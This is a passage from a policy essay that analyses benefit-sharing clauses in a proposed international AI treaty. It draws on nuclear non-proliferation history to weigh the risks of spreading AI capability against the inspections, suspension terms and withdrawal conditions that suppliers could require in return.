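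Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, argued instead that sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available, and that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. His government was promoting exports of American AI at the time. His argument was close to Bush's in 2004 that countries do not need enrichment to benefit from nuclear energy.

National AI projects vary widely. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, based a recent version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. This gives Singapore control over the model's languages and local use, and adds little danger because anyone can already download Qwen.

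India wanted a model of its own, so in April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build one and gave the company the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 1,000-chip cluster, training continuously on those chips for six months would use about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 26 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans a training run, and more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. In September 2025, Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights that they had trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, also well above the MIRI draft's limit.

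Sarvam was meant to serve India's many languages, and the Swiss published their data and methods so that others could check them. Neither project looks like an attempt to build a weapon, but a strict compute limit would have stopped both. A treaty that relied on such a limit would therefore need to offer these countries something better than a subscription.

### Services cut off for political reasons

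Governments that worry about foreign technology can point to several recent cases.

- In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. The American company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from satellite images supplied through a US government programme.
- In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.
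- In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it over its Russian part-owner. India did not recognise those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

AI models are subject to the same kind of politics. Dennis and colleagues record that in January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria from their services. That September, Anthropic also barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by firms from China or other excluded countries.

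None of these cases involved a supplier taking an AI model away from a government that had joined an agreement and kept its terms. The first three did not involve AI models, and two of those interruptions lasted about a week. The cases suggest that a sudden cut-off is uncommon, as it has been for nuclear fuel. But a reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, so its owner has time to find another supplier, whereas a hosted model can become unavailable immediately.

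A supplier can use its position without cutting anyone off. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for an agreement that mainly serves its own interests. The Gulf chip deals followed a similar sequence. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf in 2023, and later granted them with conditions. The Emirates got the chips they wanted, so this was at most a mild form of coercion, but a poorer country would have less to bargain with.

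Dennis and colleagues also describe how a generous arrangement could become coercive. Once a recipient has built its public services around a supplier's model, the supplier could threaten to withdraw access unless the recipient changes some unrelated policy. Even a supplier that only broke its promise could leave the recipient worse off than if the recipient had never relied on the offer. They give the NPT as an example of restrictions that had a real safety purpose but also created lasting inequality between states.

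### Compromises between supply and control

A country that can use models from several companies is harder to threaten, but only if those companies would not all leave at once. The three American developers had almost identical lists of excluded countries, so real protection would mean using both American and Chinese models, or keeping an open-weight model in reserve. Some states can also bargain as large customers. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as OpenAI's second-largest market and suggest that it could use its market power to demand better terms, but few likely recipients could do the same.

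A supplier could run its model in a data centre in the recipient's country. This would keep the service going if an international cable failed and let local courts reach the machines. But the supplier would still be subject to its home government, which could order it to stop the service. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data held by the company. If the weights were on sealed chips that need a licence, a one-year licence would let the recipient run the model for about as long as a load of fuel runs a reactor, but the supplier would have no sure way to stop misuse during that year.

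Nuclear firms use the term "black box" for shared ownership without access to the technology. Russia's enrichment centre at Angarsk lets other countries buy shares, sit on its board, and receive either enriched uranium or part of the profits, but they never see how the centrifuges work. An AI version could let members vote on prices and on when the service may be suspended, while only the operator's staff handled the model weights. UNIDIR thinks many states would find this more attractive than a fuel bank because it gives them a stake in the industry. It would do little for a country that wants its engineers to learn how the technology works. Eurodif also shows why no single member should control the company. Germany proposed to avoid such control in enrichment by building a plant on territory administered by the IAEA, but nobody built it.

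**Binding limits on cutting off supply.** Britain proposed that supplier governments approve nuclear fuel exports in advance and promise not to revoke them for political reasons. The IAEA would judge whether a customer had kept its non-proliferation commitments. A similar promise for AI would let the supplier suspend access over a breach of the agreement, but not over a trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations. No international body yet has comparable authority to decide whether a state has misused an AI model, so the supplier would decide whether a breach had occurred.

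In all these compromises, the power to withdraw access limits the spread of dangerous capability but also makes the supply unreliable. A recipient might reasonably ask for 90 days' notice so that its hospitals could move to another model. But if it was secretly training its own model on the answers, and collected them at Alibaba's peak rate, it could gather about 270 million more exchanges during those 90 days, far more than Anthropic counted in Alibaba's whole campaign.

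The supplier could avoid most of this by slowing the service instead of stopping it. The health ministry in the earlier example, whose 10,000 doctors each asked 20 questions a day, would need 18 million exchanges over 90 days. A supplier could guarantee that many exchanges for the notice period, allow no more, and immediately switch off the functions for finding software flaws. The hospitals would keep working, and a cheating government would get about a fifteenth of what it could otherwise have taken. A government that feared a cut-off could accept those terms, but they would not satisfy one that wanted its own AI industry.

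## How much sharing adds when capability spreads anyway

A state that wants its own AI can often get a capable model without signing an agreement, by waiting for a company to publish one. The strength of the critics' fourth premise, that sharing gives recipients the capability sooner, therefore depends on how long they would otherwise have to wait.

Marginal risk is the risk with sharing minus the risk without it. It depends on when it is measured, because most capabilities spread eventually and sharing mostly makes them available sooner. Suppose a supplier gives a government a model in January that the government could have downloaded in May. In March, the government has the model only because the supplier shared it, but by June the sharing makes almost no difference. If the recipient gets a capability in month *S* with sharing and in month *N* without it, sharing adds *N* − *S* months in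 which somebody could misuse it.

Those early months can be the most dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute treats the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to repair their systems using the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps). An attacker who gets an equally good model during that time will find more systems unrepaired. Some harm also continues after the head start ends. An engineered virus released in February could still be spreading in June.

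### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the best closed model was not clearly better. In an earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a lag of three months.

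Epoch used a lenient test of whether an open-weight model had caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted a model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 figure for the lag in cyber skills, four to seven months, comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute has fewer of the long tests and treats them as weaker evidence. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

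Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer figure, from October 2026, that puts the cyber lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, so the lag is similar in at least one skill unrelated to security.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

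A bigger problem with using any of these figures as a forecast is that they measure how long ago the leading models had the ability open-weight models have now. A supplier needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's leaders. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index of general ability, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, the best closed model had reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open-weight model will reach that score.

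The UK AI Security Institute makes the same point about cyber. It found that two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and it does not claim that open-weight models will repeat those jumps after the usual delay. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models.

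### How fast training gets cheaper

A recipient that cannot download a model may eventually be able to train one, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

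Training costs fall because each dollar buys more computing and developers need less computing for the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gains at about 1.3 times for hardware and 3 times for training methods. Together they cut the cost to about a quarter each year (1.3 × 3 = 3.9). A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $26 million in a year and less than $7 million in two.

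The hardware figure is fairly uncontroversial, but estimates of the gain from better methods and data differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about 3 and 4 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10, but its individual results ran from 2 to 400, and it calls the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates and offers a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

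Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. The older estimates cover only the first, general stage of training and leave out later work on reasoning. They also often try to measure frontier progress, meaning how far improved methods help the leaders advance. A supplier worried about diffusion needs to measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match an ability someone has already achieved. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can distil the leader's model.

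In December 2025 MIRI published an estimate of catch-up alone. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* grouped models released since 2023 by ability and tracked the least computing anyone had used to reach each level. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median and almost 60-fold by a weighted average, but the rates behind that average ranged from about 9-fold to about 30,000-fold. A critic argued in the comments that a method with such scattered results could not be trusted, and that newer models may have had more practice at the tests.

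The two sides were closer than this suggests. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the computing needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. MIRI's essay gave an overall estimate of 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

Comparing two models gives a rough check. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher on Epoch's index and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. Training compute therefore fell nearly threefold a year between the two models. Because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster.

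The choice of estimate makes a large difference to a treaty. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the 10²⁴ at which the MIRI draft bans a run. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations will match today's runs of 10²⁶ after log 100 ÷ log *r* years.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until 10²⁴ operations match 10²⁶ today |
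|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 13 to 14 months |

The 1,000-chip cluster described earlier could complete such a run in about a month. A small country might still wait longer than the table suggests. In its survey, Epoch suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data, some of it produced with strong models, and from a few design changes that help most in very large runs. In one experiment, replacing an older design with the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about 6 in a small run and 26 in a run 30 times larger. A recipient with little computing and poor data would gain less from both.

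### Cheaper access and the leaders' own gains

Pilz and his co-authors distinguish two effects of falling costs. More people can reach a given level of capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the leaders, can do more with the same money (the performance effect).

They illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X", which a model gains once it performs well enough. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As methods improve, the biggest investor can train one, then a medium-sized company, and finally an individual. By then the biggest investor has models that are far more capable. Leaders have also been spending more each year, with the computing used for the largest models growing about fivefold annually, so their advantage can widen even while older abilities spread.

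This is reassuring for a supplier worried about its lead, because it can share a model that others will soon match and still stay ahead. It is less reassuring about misuse, because the danger of Capability X depends on what it can do, however far ahead the leader is. If Capability X is finding software flaws, the leader can use its stronger model to find and fix them first. If it is designing a toxin, the leader may not find a cure in time, even with a better model. Pilz and colleagues think biology in particular may favour the attacker.

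The access effect can also spread dangerous abilities without the leaders' involvement, because some of these abilities may come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, an early system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, or about four minutes on the 1,000-chip cluster. AlphaFold is a scientific tool, but Pilz and colleagues expect that similar tools could help someone design a weapon. Sharing such a tool would add little if its methods and data were public, since almost anyone could train it.

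Methods that companies keep secret spread more slowly. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019, but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished advances to reach others mainly through leaks, independent discovery and people changing jobs. Under a benefit-sharing clause, teaching a recipient's engineers an unpublished training method could therefore save the recipient more time than giving it a model, because someone else may publish an equally good model within months.

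### An invented example, with and without a treaty

Suppose a supplier could share a dangerous model with a recipient today, a company will release an equally capable open-weight model in four months, and the recipient could train its own in 24 months. These numbers are invented but fall within the range of the estimates above.

With no limits on open release, the recipient will have the capability in four months whatever the supplier does. Sharing adds four months.

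Now suppose the agreement that contains the clause also stops open release. The recipient can no longer download the model and would have to train one itself. Sharing the model today would then give the recipient the capability 24 months sooner. That is six times the head start it would get from sharing if open release continued.

The treaty might also delay the recipient's own model. The MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that holding AI progress back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, which the MIRI draft proposes. If the 24-month wait came from a tenfold yearly fall in the computing needed, and research limits slowed that fall to twofold, the wait would grow to almost 80 months. Sharing would then give the recipient the capability almost 80 months sooner than it could develop it alone.

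| What the agreement does | When the recipient would have the capability without sharing | Months that sharing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves open release alone | Month 4 | 4 |
| Stops open release | Month 24 | 24 |
| Stops open release and slows research | About month 80 | About 80 |

A four-month lag therefore does not show that a benefit-sharing clause would be harmless. The lag was observed while companies were free to publish their models' weights. They still are, and The Next Web reports that even the White House's voluntary reviews of closed models for cyber risk do not seem to cover open ones so far. But the strictest proposals aim to end that freedom.

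Critics can also misuse the example, because the 24 months come from comparing a treaty with the clause to the same treaty without it, and states might not agree to the second. The invented case can be extended to 100 states that could all run the model once it is public and could each build their own after 24 months. With no agreement, all 100 have the model from month 4, which makes 100 × 20 = 2,000 state-months of access over two years. An agreement that stops open release and shares the model with ten members reduces the total to 10 × 24 = 240. A treaty with no sharing would reduce it to zero, but if the ten refuse to join and the treaty collapses, the total returns to 2,000.

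This count ignores criminals, who would also benefit from open release. It also assumes that the ten recipients keep the weights secure. If one of them let the weights leak onto the internet in month 6, the other 90 states would have the model for 18 months, and the total would rise to 1,860, eliminating almost all of the treaty's advantage.

A treaty can delay the spread of capability only for models that nobody has released yet. Barnett also classes progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. When people can already download a model with a given ability, sharing weights that provide the same ability adds almost no risk under any agreement, and negotiators can leave that risk out of the argument.

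### When nobody publishes an equivalent

The four-month figure applies only if some company releases a comparable model. That may never happen for the strongest restricted models, such as Mythos 5 or the full cyber version of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch says one reason its figure may be too low is that companies hold some models back, and a model without a public score can't widen the measured gap.

The companies that publish weights may also stop. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but Epoch's database lists its large Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. Alibaba may have had commercial motives, but a developer could also withhold a model as capable as Astra because it or its government worried about misuse. If every company withheld such models, a recipient would have to wait until it could train or steal one, which could take several years even without a treaty.

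Nobody can know in advance whether an open equivalent of a restricted model will appear. If a supplier shares the model because it wrongly expects one, it gives away a capability that might have remained with two or three companies. If it withholds the model and an equivalent does appear, the recipient gets the capability a few months later than it could have. Withholding by mistake is much easier to correct than sharing by mistake, which is a reason to share restricted models only after an equivalent has appeared.

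### When a recipient can't use what it gets

Sharing weights may also add less than the example implies, because a recipient cannot use them without chips and skilled staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it could download weights in 4 months, train enough staff in 12 and buy chips in 18. Sharing weights today would not give it the capability any sooner, because it would still have no chips until month 18. A clause that supplied weights, chips and staff together would give it the capability 18 months sooner. Negotiators who assess each item separately could therefore judge each one harmless and approve all three, even though the combination is dangerous.

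How many chips a recipient needs depends on what it wants to do. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A chip shortage is therefore a serious obstacle to building a better model or serving a whole health system, but a small one for a single team that wants to attack a neighbour's computers.

Such a team could afford to run open-weight models. In the UK AI Security Institute's long attack simulations, a full attempt cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A poor recipient could afford that, as could anyone else with an internet connection,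 so a treaty that shared GLM-5.3 would add almost nothing to the danger.

### Little danger, and little reason to sign

Dennis and colleagues list redundancy first among the challenges to benefit sharing. If AI's benefits spread quickly through ordinary markets, a special sharing programme may be unnecessary. They note that API prices have been falling, that most people will never need to build their own AI system, and that most of the world can already use free models near the frontier.

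The spread of capability weakens both the case against sharing and the case for it. If a recipient could download the same model in four months, sharing it adds only four months of danger, but the offer also saves the recipient only four months of waiting. No government would accept inspectors in its data centres for that. An agreement that stopped open release would make the offer much more attractive but also more dangerous, because recipients could no longer download the model later.

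However, sharing can become less dangerous without becoming less attractive. A free model still costs money to run, and a country may want cheap access, reliable electricity for a data centre or a medical tool in its own language long after the underlying capability has become public. Such help is valuable to a poor country, and it adds little danger because the capability is already widely available.

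That is a weaker inducement for richer states, which can pay for those things themselves but lack early access to the newest models. At the current lag, models supplied a year after release would be no better than those they could already download. To interest richer states, a supplier would have to share models within roughly four to seven months of release, when the models are still ahead of open alternatives and sharing them still adds risk.

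## What suppliers can require in return

A supplier that takes on some risk by sharing can ask for inspections and limits in exchange. Defenders of benefit-sharing clauses argue that this trade makes the world safer overall, because many states wouldn't accept either without a reward.

### An assisted member and an unassisted outsider

Judging that argument means comparing a state that joins the agreement and gets help with the same state outside it, where it would get no help and admit no inspectors. The supplier gains most if the state would have stayed out without the help. If the state would have joined anyway, the supplier has increased the state's capability and gained nothing in return.

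One useful measure is warning time, the time other governments have between discovering a dangerous project and its completion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state outside the agreement needs 36 months to build a dangerous system in secret, and other governments find out after 30. They have six months to respond. A member that receives aid might need only 12 months, but if inspectors notice the project after one month, other governments have 11 months to respond. They have more warning even though the member can build the system sooner. If inspectors take eight months to notice, the warning falls to four months and the aid has made things worse.

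American nuclear law contains a similar test. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that before officials let a country reprocess American-supplied fuel at a newer plant, they must give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a bomb. The test suits slow projects but not misuse of an existing AI model, which can begin at once.

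The nuclear record gives the defenders some support. In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons, but according to Robichaud's Asterisk essay, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since India's test. NPT membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. No state that joined as a non-nuclear member is known to have tested a weapon before leaving.

It is harder to show that the promise of aid kept the number of nuclear states low. Robichaud attributes the low number to security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against the bomb, but doesn't list peaceful aid. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all gave up their weapons work before they joined the treaty. Among the treaty's members, Romania and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium, and Iraq ran a hidden weapons programme. The statistical studies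 are also inconclusive.

### Conditions on nuclear supply

Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. Iraq showed that these checks reveal little about places a government doesn't declare. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more sites at short notice. It binds only the states that accept it, about 140 when Robichaud wrote.

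Individual suppliers can ask for more. Kerr and Nikitin list nine conditions that American law sets for nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. Inspections of whatever the United States supplies must continue permanently. The recipient needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material or passes it to another country. If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment, along with any plutonium the recipient made with them. The same conditions also cover plants that the recipient builds using sensitive American technology.

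A supplier can consent case by case or for many years in advance. From 1978, Japan asked for American approval each time it wanted to send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. In 1988, the United States gave advance consent for 30 years. This let Japan plan its energy programme with more confidence, but the United States gave up most of its chances to refuse.

American law does not require recipients to promise never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates made that promise in 2009, and specialists call it the "gold standard". In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that permits both activities and does not require the Additional Protocol, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. The agreement went to Congress for review,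 The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* reports. The UAE's agreement lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones, so the concession to Saudi Arabia could lead to another.

India fits the idea that supply rewards membership even less well. It never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the United States agreed to nuclear trade with it and persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception. NTI notes that the United States later let India reprocess American-supplied fuel, and that critics saw these steps as undermining decades of American policy. Inspectors did gain access to more of India's civilian plants, but India had built a bomb and still obtained much of what other states had received for agreeing not to build one.

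### Taiwan's reactor and North Korea's plutonium

Taiwan shows what a supplier can achieve while a recipient still depends on it. Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same general type as India's CIRUS, and it started up in 1973. Taiwan also began work on separating plutonium. In 1976, after the United States warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk, Taiwan promised to stop but continued some of the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the reactor, and Taiwan shut it down that year and gave up its heavy water.

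American-designed power reactors then produced a large share of Taiwan's electricity, and Taiwan needed imported fuel to run them. Taiwan also relied on the United States for weapons and protection against China, which probably mattered more. An AI supplier that offers only chips and models would have much less leverage. The United States also relied on an informant, because IAEA inspections of the reactor had not exposed the whole effort.

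North Korea had fewer ties that others could threaten to cut. The Soviet Union trained North Korea's early nuclear scientists and gave it a small research reactor. North Korea later built a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant on its own, and joined the NPT in 1985. Inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found that the country's account of its plutonium was wrong. When the IAEA's board suspended most technical aid in June 1994, North Korea quit the agency within days.

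A deal with the United States froze the reactor later that year but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced it was leaving the NPT. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that the IAEA had been monitoring, and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed one day was enough, because it had served the rest of its notice when it threatened to leave in 1993. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the continuing dispute over whether the withdrawal was legitimate.

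North Korea had built most of what it kept, so its case is weak evidence about the danger of aid, but it does show that a state can leave the NPT without giving anything back. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to recover their exports from any state that withdraws. That right is useful for fresh fuel or heavy water, but much less so for a reactor that has been running for years, because the core is too radioactive to ship back.

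### Which conditions carry over to AI

Inspection carries over best from nuclear agreements to AI, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count the chips and look for tampering. Belfield suggests checking only randomly chosen chips or racks, which would protect trade secrets. He also points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree its model for full inspections, so a new AI agency might have weak powers for some time.

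In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose a rough equivalent of the Additional Protocol. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would probably stop anyone from removing a thousand chips, but not from sending a model over the internet. Every member of the Council would have to agree to the inspection, so one government could block it to protect an ally.

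The AI equivalent of requiring consent to reprocessing would be requiring the supplier's consent to retrain a shared model. If the model runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can enforce this by refusing the job, but if the recipient can read the weights, the supplier has to rely on the recipient's promise not to retrain it without consent. The AI equivalent of American law's rule about plants built with American technology would apply the same conditions to any model trained on a shared model's answers. This rule is worth writing into an agreement because it would make a confirmed case of distillation a clear breach, but inspectors would first have to prove where the new model's abilities came from.

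The AI equivalent of a pledge not to enrich uranium would be a pledge not to train models above a set limit. Inspectors can enforce this pledge at declared sites if they can tell training from ordinary use.

**Suspension.** In two past cases, suspending a state's aid or rights did not remove the capabilities it already had. The IAEA can suspend its aid to a state that breaks the rules, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions. In 2007 the agency's board cut or froze 22 of 55 aid projects for Iran, and Iran went on enriching uranium with its own centrifuges. Wasil and colleagues describe a comparable penalty under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members suspended some of Syria's rights after it used chemical weapons.

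Suspension would work better for hosted access and cloud rental, which a recipient uses continuously and a supplier can end within minutes. A supplier that ships chips can refuse further deliveries. Belfield thinks this would hurt recipients, because chips go out of date too quickly for states to usefully stockpile them. It would hurt a state that wants to stay at the frontier, but its old chips would still run a dangerous model. Suspension has no effect on weights already delivered or people trained.

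**Return on exit.** The worst case for a supplier, according to *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It, is a state that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry as the treaty permits and then leaves. To guard against this, *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It and the MIRI draft both require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond any withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. They also concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons.

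Finke prefers four months' notice of withdrawal, for a different reason. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement is catching up, and members need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. His notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. For benefit sharing, the length of the notice period matters less than whether deliveries continue during it. If they continued for a year after a state announced its departure, the supplier would be equipping a state that had already decided to leave.

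### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an invented example. It assumes that the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, as the MIRI draft does, and requires consent for runs above 10²². It also assumes that members report all purchases of AI chips.

| What the supplier shares | Conditions on entry | Conditions during use | On exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and finished products | Join the treaty | Report how public bodies spend the money | Payments and deliveries stop |
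| Hosted access | Name the bodies that will use it, with separate approval for cyber and biology functions | No training of other models on the answers without consent | Sensitive functions stop at once, ordinary ones after 90 days |
| Cloud compute | Identify customers and declare uses | Supplier monitors the work and approves training runs above 10²² operations | Training stops at once, public services after 90 days |
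| Chips | Declare the site and admit inspectors before delivery | Resident inspectors, with small deliveries that replace old chips | Inspectors disable the chips within 30 days, then remove them |
| Weights | Only models the supplier would be willing to publish | None that the supplier can rely on | Nothing to recover |
| Training for staff | Open courses, but no placements in frontier training teams | Supplier reviews what advanced courses teach | New courses stop |

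The conditions on entry are strictest where suspension is weakest, so the supplier can be more generous with hosted access than with weights.

The clause also needs a rule for suspected breaches. Under this rule, the supplier may immediately freeze deliveries, large training runs and sensitive functions, but must keep ordinary hospital and school services running. The freeze ends after 30 days unless the other members confirm it by then.

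Suppose a country joins and asks for help with its health service. It gets hosted access for its clinics, an openly available crop-disease model, courses for its engineers and 300 chips in an inspected data centre. On the assumptions used earlier for the 1,000-chip cluster, 300 chips would need about 96 days to reach the banned level. After three years without a breach, the country asks for another 300. Doubling the number of chips would cut the warning time to about 48 days, so the supplier offers to replace the old chips instead. If the new chips are twice as fast, it should send only 150 to keep the warning time at about 96 days. The country may reasonably complain that good behaviour has earned it no extra computing power. The supplier could then rent it more capacity in a data centre abroad.

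Suppose a state is suspected of a breach because power meters at its site have shown a pattern typical of large-scale training for ten days, and nobody has asked for consent. At full speed the chips would pass 10²² operations in less than a day, and after ten days they could have done about a tenth of a banned run. The operator says the chips were processing a backlog of medical scans. The supplier freezes sensitive functions and new deliveries, while clinics keep their ordinary access. Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match.

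If the results match, the supplier lifts the freeze and makes up any missed deliveries. If they don't, and the state refuses to stop, the other members have about 86 days before the chips reach the banned level. They can end the hosted and cloud services and threaten sanctions, but they cannot switch off the chips from abroad unless they have already installed a reliable way to do so. The clause gives them time, but to make the state stop they still need something like the leverage the United States had over Taiwan.

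A state that withdraws gives 12 months' notice. Deliveries and training on rented machines stop the day it gives notice, and clinics have 90 days to find another service. Inspectors disable the chips within 30 days, well before 300 chips could complete a banned run. The state keeps its trained engineers, its records of past answers and the crop-disease model. If the supplier followed the entry rules, none of these should bring the state much closer to a dangerous capability.

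If the recipient behaves like North Korea, it will expel the inspectors on the first day and keep the chips. The members will then have 96 days to respond, because the supplier chose to deliver only 300 chips. Delivering 3,000 would have left them fewer than ten days.

These cases cover only what the supplier provides. A state with money could buy more chips from a seller outside the treaty, just as Saudi Arabia could have bought reactors from Russia. Rival AI suppliers would therefore have to agree on the same conditions, or recipients could choose the most lenient supplier.

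### The unequal-tiers objection

The NPT divided the world into five states that could keep their nuclear weapons and others that could not acquire any. The illustrative clause creates a similar division. Recipients admit resident inspectors, accept small deliveries and give up their chips if they leave. A supplier that breaks its promises loses nothing under the clause, and it can keep using models far stronger than those it shares.

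Belfield expects critics to attack his proposal for conditional chip exports as an unfair divide of this kind. He thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on what they can buy. MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs in the United States and China too, so it is more equal in that respect. But those two countries would run their own checks on everyone else. The Executive Council could amend the treaty by consensus, while other parties could only make recommendations.

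Suppliers could narrow the gap by accepting the same inspections in their own data centres. They could also deposit money that would go to a recipient if they cut that recipient off without a confirmed breach. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic option, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Recipients could ask to share control of such switches, though few suppliers would risk letting a small state shut down their industry.

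Defenders of unequal terms can argue that some inequality is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, and that a poor country may prefer a useful service on those terms to no service at all. Many governments accepted the NPT on roughly that basis. But the nuclear powers still have their weapons, more than fifty years after the treaty's promise of disarmament talks, so recipients of AI would have good reason to want limits on suppliers in force from the first day. India has stayed out of the NPT partly because it considers the treaty discriminatory, and it obtained nuclear trade anyway. A large country with good engineers could stay out of an AI agreement on the same reasoning.
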